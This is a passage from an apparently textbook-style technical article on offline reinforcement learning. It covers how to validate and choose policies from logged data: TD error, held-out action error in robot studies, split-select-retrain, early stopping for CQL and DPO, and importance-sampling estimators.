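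A log rarely allows this because it records only one outcome from each moment, such as the single 14:10 reading that followed 14:05 on that July afternoon. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem, and van der Laan and colleagues credit it to work by Baird in 1995. A simulator that can return to a saved state avoids the problem easily. In a log, the engineer could look for two rows with similar readings, but pooling similar rows is a form of regression, with its own errors and settings. Some validation methods avoid the variance term, but they typically need an extra regression for each candidate or a well-chosen set of test functions.

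Even without the variance, the Bellman residual is an average over the logged data, so it can be small when the Q-function is badly wrong for the states and actions the new policy would reach.

TD error can also mislead when the variance term hardly matters. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, ranked policies for the simulated robot Hopper by TD error. On a log that mixed expert and mediocre episodes, the policy with the lowest error earned a return of 328, while the best available earned 3,658. On a purely mediocre log, the returns were 1,476 and 2,470. Hopper's simulated physics is deterministic, so random transitions can't be the main cause. Nie and colleagues attribute the problem to overestimated Q-values. They computed the errors on the training data, so the result is a reason for caution about TD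 error in general but doesn't test held-out TD error.

### Held-out scores and a real robot

Held-out error should predict performance best in imitation learning, where the policy is trained only to copy the recorded actions. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested this on a low-cost robot arm that had to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket.

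The study covered four kinds of policy. ACT predicts a stretch of joint movements directly. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a movement remains. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ are pretrained models that take camera images and an instruction in words. Each learned from 12 to 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. Cowling also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on "trimmed" recordings, which left out the idle moments before the person first moved.

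He scored 82 checkpoints (saved versions of the policies) on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 trials on the arm. The main score was action error, the average absolute difference between the policy's commanded joint positions and the recorded ones. The table gives the rank correlation between action error and success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success.

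| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints with equal numbers of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

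The correlations in the first column are fairly strong, especially for ACT, but the second column shows that they would be about as strong if they came only from the number of demonstrations, since more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success. The engineer already knows how many demonstrations she used, so the error may add little to what she could predict from that number. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Four SmolVLA models that differed only in their random seed had held-out errors within about 1% of each other, yet they got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials.

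Comparing different kinds of policy by held-out error was misleading. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower errors tended to do worse. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Part of this is an artefact, because errors grow with how far ahead a policy predicts, and Cowling scored Diffusion Policy over 24 steps and ACT over 100. However, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ were both scored over 50 steps and had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), yet they succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials.

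The main reason was that the arm often never left its rest position. This happened in 96% of the untrimmed Diffusion Policy's trials and 47% of SmolVLA's, but never with ACT or $\pi_{0.5}$. A set of demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the person always moved in the end. In the idle moments at the start of a recording, holding still is even the correct answer, so a policy that never moves scores well there. Trimming those moments raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while its held-out scores got slightly worse. (The trimmed held-out set has different frames, so those scores are not strictly comparable.)

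Lighting also affected the results. The trials took place in dimmer light than the recordings, and in brighter light the untrimmed policies started in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2. Held-out recordings could not have revealed this either, because they were made in the same light as the training recordings.

Held-out error was informative about success once the arm moved. Among the trials that SmolVLA started, the correlation between held-out error and success was −0.81, and the gap in success rate between SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ narrowed to 71% versus 73%.

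Cowling also found that two held-out scores for the same policy can move in opposite directions. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the held-out training loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the held-out action error stayed level or fell, by as much as 29%. The loss measures how well the network removes artificial noise from recorded movements, averaged over every noise level, but the robot executes only the finished movement. As the network memorises its training movements, it gets worse at removing noise from unseen ones at many noise levels, even though the finished movement gets closer to the right one.

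The study is limited to one task on one arm in one laboratory. Most checkpoints had only ten trials, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, so noise may partly explain why the study found no correlation among similar checkpoints. It also tests only imitation, with no rewards or Q-functions. Action error would probably be an even poorer guide to the performance of a policy trained to improve on the recorded actions.

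A simulator can remove most of the noise. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, ran 1,000 simulated trials for each version of a policy that moves a chess king between named squares. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded. The loss then more than doubled as success rose to 10%. Action error didn't separate good models from bad any better. At about 79,000 updates, models trained on 100 to 10,000 demonstrations all had errors of 22 to 24 mm, but their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. Each setting had only one training run, but differences that large are unlikely to be luck.

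*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reported that policy success could rise while validation loss also rose, and that adding more validation data did not improve the choice of policy.

Some of these results occur because an average error treats all deviations alike. *RACE* (2026) points out that a policy that observes the results of its actions can correct some deviations, while others make the task impossible to finish. For example, a gripper can carry a bottle along many paths, but it has to close in the right place to pick the bottle up.

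*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to pick out the decisive segments of each demonstration, such as grasping, and measures the error only there, after some corrections for timing. Over 27 simulated policies, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. Error measured over whole demonstrations ranked five stages of training perfectly. But among models trained on different amounts of data, higher error went with higher success (a rank correlation of +0.90), and choosing among three architectures by this error would have selected one with a success rate 26 percentage points below the best.

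### When held-out error does track performance

In *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob, Islam and Precup (2021) reached a much more favourable conclusion, that validation can even guarantee an improvement. They trained behaviour cloning and several offline algorithms on between 5,000 and a million recorded steps of expert data from D4RL, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and measured action error on 2,000 held-out expert episodes. Lower error went with higher return. For example, TD3+BC did best in most tasks with a million steps and worst with 5,000, where its held-out error was also the highest.

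That conclusion goes too far, but the correlation makes sense under their conditions. When the log comes from one consistent expert who performs close to the best possible level, copying the expert is the right thing to do, and departing from the expert's choices usually lowers performance. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the lost performance is also small if the error rate is tiny. The correlation also depends on the new policy starting from the same kinds of situation as the expert.

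Even in this study, an algorithm called DAC had a worse held-out error than the offline methods but performed better. DAC had also learned from a million steps of its own interaction with the simulator. Arnob and colleagues accept that validation is most useful for comparing algorithms that mimic the expert. Much of the variation in their results also came from the amount of training data, and they did not check, as Cowling later did, whether held-out error predicts performance among models trained on equal amounts.

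None of this helps a building owner who hopes to beat a mediocre operator, since the log then contains no expert to copy.

### Splitting the log to compare value estimates

Splitting the data can still help if the held-out score is an estimate of the policy's value. Two common choices are weighted importance sampling, which reweights recorded episodes by how much more likely the new policy was to produce them, and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which learns the new policy's Q-function by repeated regression. Nie and colleagues built a method called *split-select-retrain* around such estimates. Its input is a list of candidate recipes, each an algorithm with particular settings:

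1. Randomly assign half the episodes to training and half to validation. Do this $K$ times, for instance five.
2. In each split, train a policy with every recipe on the training half, and estimate its value on the validation half.
3. Average each recipe's $K$ estimates and select the recipe with the highest average.
4. Retrain that recipe on all the episodes and deploy the resulting policy.

Retraining on the full log after cross-validation matters when data are scarce, because a policy trained on half of a small log is often much worse than one trained on all of it. But retraining leaves no held-out data for estimating the final policy's value.

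Repeating the split helps because good episodes may be rare. Nie and colleagues prove that in some problems, using a single split leads to the wrong recipe with substantial probability, while averaging over enough splits almost certainly leads to the right one. Their example is a chain of six states with a large reward at the top and two actions, one step up or one step down. The behaviour policy chooses at random for six steps, so all $2^6 = 64$ action sequences are equally likely, and only one earns the large reward. A log of 200 episodes should contain that sequence about three times.

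The six recipes in the example plan one to six steps ahead, and only the last can find the large reward. It needs a copy of the good episode in the training half to learn the right policy, and the evaluator needs one in the validation half to recognise that policy as good. With three copies, the chance that they all land in the same half is

$$2 \times \frac{100}{200}\times\frac{99}{199}\times\frac{98}{198} \approx 24.6\%$$

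A single split therefore fails about a quarter of the time. With many splits, the roughly three quarters that succeed outweigh the rest.

The proof assumes that the log contains exactly three copies. If a log contains only one, that copy can't be in both halves, so repeating the split won't help. In this chain, about 18% of logs with 200 episodes would contain one copy or none. Repeated splitting removes the randomness of the split but doesn't change what the log recorded, which is also random.

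Nie and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which some relevant variables were hidden from the policy. They used 1,000 simulated patients and 540 recipes, and estimated returns with weighted importance sampling. With five random splits, the chosen recipe had an average true return of 6.75, compared with 7.86 for the best available. With two splits, the result was 2.40. Ordinary two-fold cross-validation reached 0.74 and five-fold −1.92, and a single split did worst. In five-fold cross-validation, each validation set holds only a fifth of the patients, which Nie and colleagues consider too few. The method did less well on a version with all variables visible but just 200 patients, where it reached −7.85 and the best recipe −1.94. With 5,000 patients, its advantage over a single split was small.

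The choice of estimator can matter more than how the data are split. When Nie and colleagues replaced weighted importance sampling with eight versions of FQE on the 1,000 patients, the best version led to a return of 2.84 and the other seven to returns between −14 and −76. FQE assumes that the observed state contains everything relevant, which was false here.

Taking the validation set down to a single episode, as leave-one-out cross-validation does, breaks weighted importance sampling completely. If episode $i$ has return $G_i$ and is $w_i$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the estimate is

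$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With one episode, this is $w_1 G_1 / w_1 = G_1$. The weight, which was the only part that depended on the new policy, cancels. Averaging over all the held-out episodes then gives every candidate the same score, the operator's average return. (If the new policy could not have produced an episode at all, its weight is zero and the estimate is undefined.)

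### Cross-validation for one-step decisions

Some decisions, such as which news article to show a visitor, have no later consequences that matter. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit, which has a state, an action and a reward but no next state. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) showed that, in this simpler setting, cross-validation can be used to choose among different estimators of a fixed policy's value.

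They give part of the log to a candidate estimator, which returns $\hat V_k$, and the rest to an unbiased estimator that acts as the validator, such as

$$\tilde V_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i|s_i)}\, r_i$$

where $m$ is the number of validation rows. The candidate's loss is $(\hat V_k - \tilde V_k)^2$, averaged over, say, ten random splits. The method picks the candidate with the lowest average loss plus a margin for its uncertainty, and then applies that estimator to the whole log.

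The validator may be very noisy, but its noise does much less harm than the noise in a squared TD error. If $V$ is the policy's true value and the two parts of the log are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_k - \tilde V_k)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_k - V)^2\big] + \operatorname{Var}(\tilde V_k)$$

With a fixed split, the variance on the right-hand side is the same for every candidate, so the most accurate one has the lowest loss on average. In the A/B example, the variance was 1 for the true values and ¼ for the wrong ones, which reversed the ranking.

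The validator has to be unbiased. When Cief and colleagues used a learned reward model as the validator, the procedure picked that same model as the best estimator, even where it performed poorly. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation leaves only 10% of the rows for the noisy validator, and it did much worse than dividing the rows in proportion to the variances of the candidate and the validator. Under this split, a validator with three times the candidate's variance gets three quarters of the rows. More random splits also help, but with diminishing returns, because they all reuse the same rows.

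Cief and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets converted into decision problems, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class. The method consistently avoided the worst estimator and, on average, chose better estimators than two existing selection methods did. For tuning a single estimator's settings, values derived from theory were generally best where they existed, though cross-validation often matched them.

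They leave the extension to sequences of decisions for future work. An unbiased validator also requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Luo and colleagues' buildings used a deterministic rule program, so the denominator $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is zero for any setting the program would not have chosen.

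## When should offline training stop?

Neural networks learn through many small updates, and an engineer has to decide when to stop. For a model that forecasts cooling load, after every thousand updates she computes the loss on days held out from training. This loss falls while the network learns patterns that also hold on new days, and rises once the network starts to memorise its training days. She keeps the version with the lowest held-out loss. This procedure, called early stopping, works because the held-out loss estimates the error she wants to minimise, so both reach their lowest point at about the same time.

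The engineer can't plot a policy's return during offline training, because she would have to run each saved version (checkpoint) in the building to measure it. From the log, she can plot only the training objective and held-out versions of it. The objective can keep improving after the return has started to fall, because further updates fit noise in a small dataset and move the policy towards actions that the Q-function rates wrongly. According to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (Su, Luo and Zhang, 2025), standard offline algorithms often run a fixed number of updates and output the final policy without any validation.

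### A stopping rule for conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a substitute for the missing curve. They worked mainly with conservative Q-learning (CQL). They call a run overfitted if its training objective is very low but the policy's return is poor, and underfitted if the objective is very high and the return is poor. Nobody can check either definition offline, since both include the true return, so the workflow relies on signs that appear during training:

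1. Train for many updates, and track the average Q-value over the recorded state-action pairs, the TD error and the size of CQL's penalty term.
2. If the average Q-value rises and then falls while the penalty term gets very low, the run is overfitting. Take the latest checkpoint at the peak.
3. If the average does not fall and the TD error or the penalty term stays large, suspect underfitting. Train again with a more expressive model. If the errors shrink, the first run was underfitting.

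One way to judge whether a TD error is large is to divide it by $1-\gamma$, which gives a rough estimate of the resulting error in the Q-values. In a simulated task with up to 35 kinds of object, TD errors of 1 to 2 implied Q-value errors of 30 to 60, although the true Q-values of any two policies could differ by at most 30.

For overfitting, the workflow recommends limiting the Q-network, either with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or with an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the network's internal summary of the state. For underfitting, it recommends a larger policy network, or a penalty that stops the Q-network from representing successive states too similarly. If overfitting persists, $\alpha$, the weight on CQL's penalty, is probably too high. If a larger model can't reduce CQL's penalty, $\alpha$ is probably too low.

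### Why the average Q-value rises and falls

In a task with rewards of 0 or 1, the Q-values start near zero and rise as training passes the rewards back to earlier steps. The reason for the later fall is less obvious, because CQL's penalty affects this average only indirectly, through the next step. In the tabular formula given earlier, the penalty lowers some Q-values and raises others, and the changes cancel out over the operator's actions.

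Let $f_k$ be the average Q-value on the dataset after $k$ rounds of training, and $\bar r$ the average recorded reward. Let $g_k$ be the average gap between the highest Q-value in a recorded state and the Q-value of the operator's choice there. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, Kumar and colleagues derive

$$f_{k+1} - f_k = \bar r - (1-\gamma) f_k + \gamma g_k$$

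Because the gap $g_k$ is never negative, the average can fall only when it is above $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted return of the recorded behaviour. With $\bar r = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this threshold is 1. If the average has reached 1.5, it falls when the gap is below about 0.06.

CQL's penalty narrows the gap by lowering the Q-values of the actions that the policy favours. Once the gap has almost closed, the actions with the highest Q-values are mostly the operator's, and the policy goes back to copying the operator. The rule picks the last checkpoint before this happens. The derivation makes the rule plausible, but it doesn't prove that the best policy is at the peak, and Kumar and colleagues call their guidelines heuristic.

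### Tests on real robots

The workflow's best-known result supports its advice on network size, not the peak rule for when to stop. Kumar and colleagues trained a Sawyer robot arm to put a lid on a pot and to open a drawer, with 100 recorded attempts for each task. Standard CQL failed all 12 trials of each task. From offline metrics alone, they diagnosed underfitting, since the average Q-value had not fallen and the TD error was large. They then replaced the policy network's three convolutional layers with nine. The new policies succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer, about 70% overall.

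The peak rule was tested separately on a smaller arm, a WidowX, which learned to pick up and place an object from 200 attempts by a noisy script that succeeded 35% of the time. The average Q-value rose and then fell, and the rule selected the checkpoint from epoch 50, just after the peak. That checkpoint succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, while those from epochs 75, 100 and 200 succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. With nine trials each, the lead over epoch 75 is weak evidence that the selected checkpoint was better. If the two were equally good, the selected one would still lead by at least that much about one time in six. The decline by epoch 200 is harder to attribute to chance.

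Adding the information bottleneck made the choice of checkpoint less important. The average Q-value levelled off instead of falling, and the checkpoints from epochs 75, 100 and 200 succeeded in 8, 7 and 7 of 9 trials. The epoch 50 checkpoint, which was the best without the bottleneck, succeeded in only 3.

### Why the rule does not carry over to other algorithms

The peak is informative because CQL's penalty eventually pulls Q-values down. Without that penalty, a high average Q-value may only mean that the Q-function overestimates. In the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, DDPG's value estimates sometimes diverged, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest average could have selected one of the worst. IQL never pushes down the Q-values of actions its policy favours, so there is no reason to expect the same rise and fall. Kumar and colleagues adapted the workflow to one other algorithm,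 BRAC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and left other algorithms to future work.

The sign of the rewards also matters, because the theory assumes rewards of zero or more and Q-values that start at zero. A cooling controller's reward is minus the energy used, so its average Q-value would fall from zero towards −3,000 even in a healthy run. The engineer could make every reward positive by adding a constant. This doesn't change which policy is best in a plant that runs continuously, but nobody seems to have tested the rule on such data.

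### Stopping by validation TD error

Validation TD error, measured on held-out transitions, can be computed for any algorithm that learns a Q-function. It includes the unwanted variance of the TD target and covers only the logged states, but it could still help decide when to stop training if it started rising when the policy started getting worse.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) measured how much a perfect version of this signal would help. They used eight small problems, such as grid mazes, in which they could compute the true Q-function and the exact Bellman error. The algorithm alternated between collecting data and fitting the Q-function to new targets. It learned slowly with too few updates per sample, and with too many it learned quickly at first but then overfitted. They then ran each fit to convergence and went back to the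 intermediate Q-function with the lowest exact Bellman error, or to the one whose policy had the highest true return. Both rules gave only a "modest" improvement.

Neither rule is usable in practice, because one requires the true dynamics and the other running the policy. Ordinary validation TD error would probably have helped even less, because it includes a variance term that the exact Bellman error lacks. Fu and colleagues found that large networks did better than small ones despite overfitting more, which is a reason to control overfitting by stopping earlier rather than by shrinking the network.

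Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*. They studied algorithms that make many updates for each step of experience, which often hurts performance. In one experiment, they trained agents with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step on data that another agent had collected, and used several signals to choose among the four. On a simulated swimming fish, the agent with the lowest validation TD error had an average rank of 1.36, where 1 is best and random choice would give 2.5. The other signals, including training TD error, gave 2.2 to 2.4. Over seven tasks, validation TD error was only slightly better than training TD error, with an average rank of 1.61 compared with 1.70.

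Validation TD error was then used in online training. Several agents with different forms of regularisation learned from one shared pool of data, and the agent with the lowest validation TD error usually chose the next action. Over 13 simulated tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, and the next best had 3.60. It failed on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, where it settled on a poor regulariser.

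The shared pool was necessary because TD error grows with the size of the rewards an agent has found. If each agent had its own data, the agent that had made the least progress would tend to have the lowest error. A similar problem affects the choice of when to stop a single offline run. When rewards are rare, an untrained Q-function that outputs zero everywhere has almost no TD error, so TD error may be lowest at the start of training.

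The TD error is more useful when it is measured on fresh data. Li and colleagues added a new held-out episode after every ten episodes, with actions chosen by the agents under comparison, so the validation set kept up with the states and actions that current policies reached. The TD error could then expose an overrated action soon after an agent tried it. In a fixed log, the error at an untried action cannot be detected however long training continues. The agents under comparison did not act in the fish experiment, but its data came from an agent that was still learning and were much broader than the log of a building run by fixed rules.

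### The same rise and fall in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models on a fixed set of human preferences. Each row holds a prompt $x$ and two responses, of which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. This is offline learning with a single decision per episode, where the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model $\pi$ to minimise

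$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. A larger $\beta$ is meant to keep $\pi$ closer to it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. When the constraint was weak (small $\beta$), the best checkpoint came after only 25% of the first pass through the data. The decline after that point began before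 training had repeated any example, so repetition cannot explain it.

The usual training statistics did not show when the models began to deteriorate. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy in telling preferred from rejected responses had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, there was a weak relation, but model size explained all of it, much as the number of demonstrations explained the correlations in Cowling's robot study. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated.

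The loss compares only the two recorded responses, so it does not constrain the probability of any other response. Suppose one annotator preferred response A to B, another preferred B to A, and the reference model found both equally likely. A model that gives A and B 49.5% each and an unrecorded response C 1% has the same loss as one that gives A and B 0.5% each and C 99%, even if C is nonsense. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes the same argument for win rates in general, and uses it to explain why stopping very early, or choosing checkpoints by win rate, can work better than choosing them by validation loss.

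Later work has tried to make the stopping point matter less. *RePO* (2025) filters out a preference pair once the model separates its two responses by a set margin, which amounts to early stopping for each pair. As the margin increased across six values from 0 to 1, win rates on two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters again rose and then fell, so the margin needs tuning instead of the stopping point. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues also consider the validation loss too loose a proxy for early stopping. They train several models on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which all the models assign high probability. They report consistent gains over DPO on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and good results at 34 billion. In the tabular case, their guarantee requires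 the data to cover only the comparison policy, whereas DPO's requires coverage of every policy the model could represent.

The constraint and the stopping point also interact. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models training as over once the gradient on a pair drops below some tolerance $\tau$. The bracketed difference in the DPO loss then ends at

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

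With $\tau = 0.01$, this is about 8 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 28 for $\beta = 0.05$, but only 16 for $\beta = 0.025$. Once $\beta$ is small enough, loosening the constraint by lowering it further makes the model change less, because its updates shrink toward zero sooner. Tuning $\beta$ therefore also changes when training effectively stops.

### What a practitioner can do

The simplest option is to fix the number of updates in advance, based on a similar problem where the returns could be measured. This avoids choosing a checkpoint because of a misleading signal, but the right number may not transfer. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, CQL overfitted with 50 or 100 recorded attempts and much less with more data, so a number of updates that suits a million-row benchmark may be far too high for a small log. A wrong guess does less harm if regularisation keeps performance steady over many checkpoints,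 as the bottleneck did on the WidowX arm.

The engineer can also save checkpoints throughout training, treat each as a separate candidate policy, and estimate its value from the log. The peak rule can shorten the list for CQL, but with other algorithms she has to rely on the value estimates, and neighbouring checkpoints may be too similar for the estimates to tell apart.

Real trials are the most reliable way to find the stopping point. Su and colleagues measured the benefit of such trials in twelve simulated tasks, where an online agent collected data and IQL then learned a policy from them. One version spent the whole budget of a million steps collecting data, while the other collected 950,000 steps and used the remaining 50,000 to test IQL's checkpoints and select the best. A score of 100 represents the online agent's performance after 1.5 million steps. Testing raised the average score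 in all twelve tasks, including from 81 to 112 on Hopper and from 73 to 103 in a large maze, though on a few tasks the gain was within the margin of error.

A developer can easily run the equivalent test on a language model by generating responses from every checkpoint and having people or another model judge them. In a building whose controller makes one decision every five minutes, 50,000 steps would take almost six months.

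## How can a new policy's performance be estimated from another policy's data?

A building owner who cannot spend months testing every checkpoint has to estimate each one's value from the operator's log. Some methods reweight the recorded outcomes to resemble what the new policy would have produced. Others use the log to model what tends to follow each action, then use that model to predict the new policy's return. Many newer estimators do both.

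### Importance sampling

Importance sampling leaves the recorded episodes as they are and changes only how much each one counts. If the new policy would produce an episode twice as often as the operator did, that episode counts double. With $n$ episodes of $H$ steps and returns $G_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

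The weight contains only the two policies' probabilities, although the probability of an episode also depends on the weather and the plant. Those factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The weight therefore equals $p_\pi(\tau)/p_\beta(\tau)$, the probability of the episode $\tau$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[w\,G] = \sum_\tau p_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

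which is the new policy's value. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and if the analyst knows the old policy's probabilities. It doesn't require the Markov assumption. As Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out, the method ignores the notion of state altogether, so it also applies to systems whose sensors miss part of what matters.

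### Why 100,000 episodes can be worth five

Take a problem with two actions, a behaviour policy that picks each of them half the time, and a target policy that picks the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Every choice of the first action multiplies an episode's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and every choice of the second multiplies it by 0.2. The weight averages 1, but after one step its second moment (the average of its square) is

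$$\tfrac12 \times 1.8^2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$$

The choices are independent, so after 20 steps the second moment is $1.64^{20} \approx 19{,}800$.

The *effective sample size* translates this into a number of episodes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single episode has all the weight. In a very large log it is close to $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, because the weights average 1. With 100,000 episodes and $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 19{,}800$, it is about 5, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as an average over five episodes run with the target policy.

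Most of the 100,000 recorded episodes have almost no effect on the estimate. The target policy picks the first action at least 18 times out of 20 in 68% of its episodes, but the behaviour policy does so in only one episode out of 5,000. About 20 recorded episodes therefore have to represent two thirds of the episodes the target policy would produce.

The effective sample size computed from a log can also be too high. The target policy picks the first action all 20 times in 12% of its episodes. A recorded episode like that would have a weight of about 127,000, but nine out of ten logs don't contain one, and in those logs the formula typically gives about 20 instead of five. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, although a low one is still a clear warning.

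The loss grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For a day of 288 steps, the second moment is almost $10^{62}$. Jiang and Xie state the general bound. If no action is more than $C_A$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most of the order of

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(C_A)^H}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The exponential factor is harmless only if $C_A$ is about $1 + 1/H$. Over 288 steps, that allows the new policy to favour any action by about 0.35% relative to the operator, and few owners would pay for a controller that differs so little.

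Jiang and Xie illustrate how much information importance sampling wastes with a system that has one state and two actions, which the behaviour policy chooses with equal probability. A moderately large log is enough to estimate each action's average reward accurately, and those two averages are enough to evaluate any policy in this system. Importance sampling instead weights whole episodes by how well they match the target policy. If that policy always picks the same action, only about one 20-step episode in a million has a weight above zero.

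### Per-decision and weighted versions

A reward cannot depend on actions that come after it. *Per-decision* importance sampling therefore weights each reward only by the choices up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\, r_t, \qquad \rho_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_\beta(a_k|s_k)}$$

The later ratios average 1 whatever has happened so far, so leaving them out introduces no bias and usually reduces noise. In the example, the second moment of the weight is 1.64 for the first reward and 141 for the tenth, but still 19,800 for the last. The refinement helps most when early rewards make up most of the return.

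*Weighted* importance sampling uses the earlier formula $\sum_i w_i G_i / \sum_i w_i$, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the recorded returns and always lies between the lowest and highest of them, while the ordinary estimate can fall far outside that range. A one-step version of the example shows both the benefit and the drawback. In it, the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, so the target policy's true value is 0.9 and the behaviour policy's is 0.5.

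| Recorded episodes | Ordinary: average estimate | Ordinary: mean squared error | Weighted: average estimate | Weighted: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.007 |

The bias is largest with a single episode, where the weight cancels, but even then the total error is only half that of the ordinary estimate. The bias shrinks quickly as episodes accumulate, but it depends on the effective number of episodes. In the 20-step example, a weighted estimate from 100,000 episodes behaves much like one from a handful, so it can still be biased towards the old policy's value.

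In practice, weighted estimates tend to be more accurate than ordinary ones. Voloshin and colleagues recommend the weighted, per-decision version when episodes are short and the two policies differ only mildly.

### When nobody knows the old policy's probabilities

Human operators don't record the probability of choosing each setting. The analyst can estimate it by supervised learning, much as in behaviour cloning, but the errors compound when the ratios are multiplied together. If every estimated ratio is 5% too high, the weight of a 20-step episode is 2.7 times too large, and the weight of a 288-step episode is more than a million times too large. A common safeguard, described in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022), is to raise any estimated probability below some floor $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. This caps each ratio at $1/\epsilon$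 but introduces bias by giving too little weight to rare actions.

Estimated probabilities can nevertheless work better than the true ones. In the one-step example, suppose the first action occurs in six of ten recorded decisions. With the true probability of 0.5, ordinary importance sampling gives $6 \times 1.8/10 = 1.08$. With the observed frequency of 0.6, the weight is $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and the estimate is exactly 0.9, because the estimated probability corrects for the first action occurring more often than expected. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) treats this effect as a paradox to explain. According to Voloshin and colleagues, however, poor estimates of the old policy make importance sampling, and the hybrid methods that use it, less accurate than simple regression.

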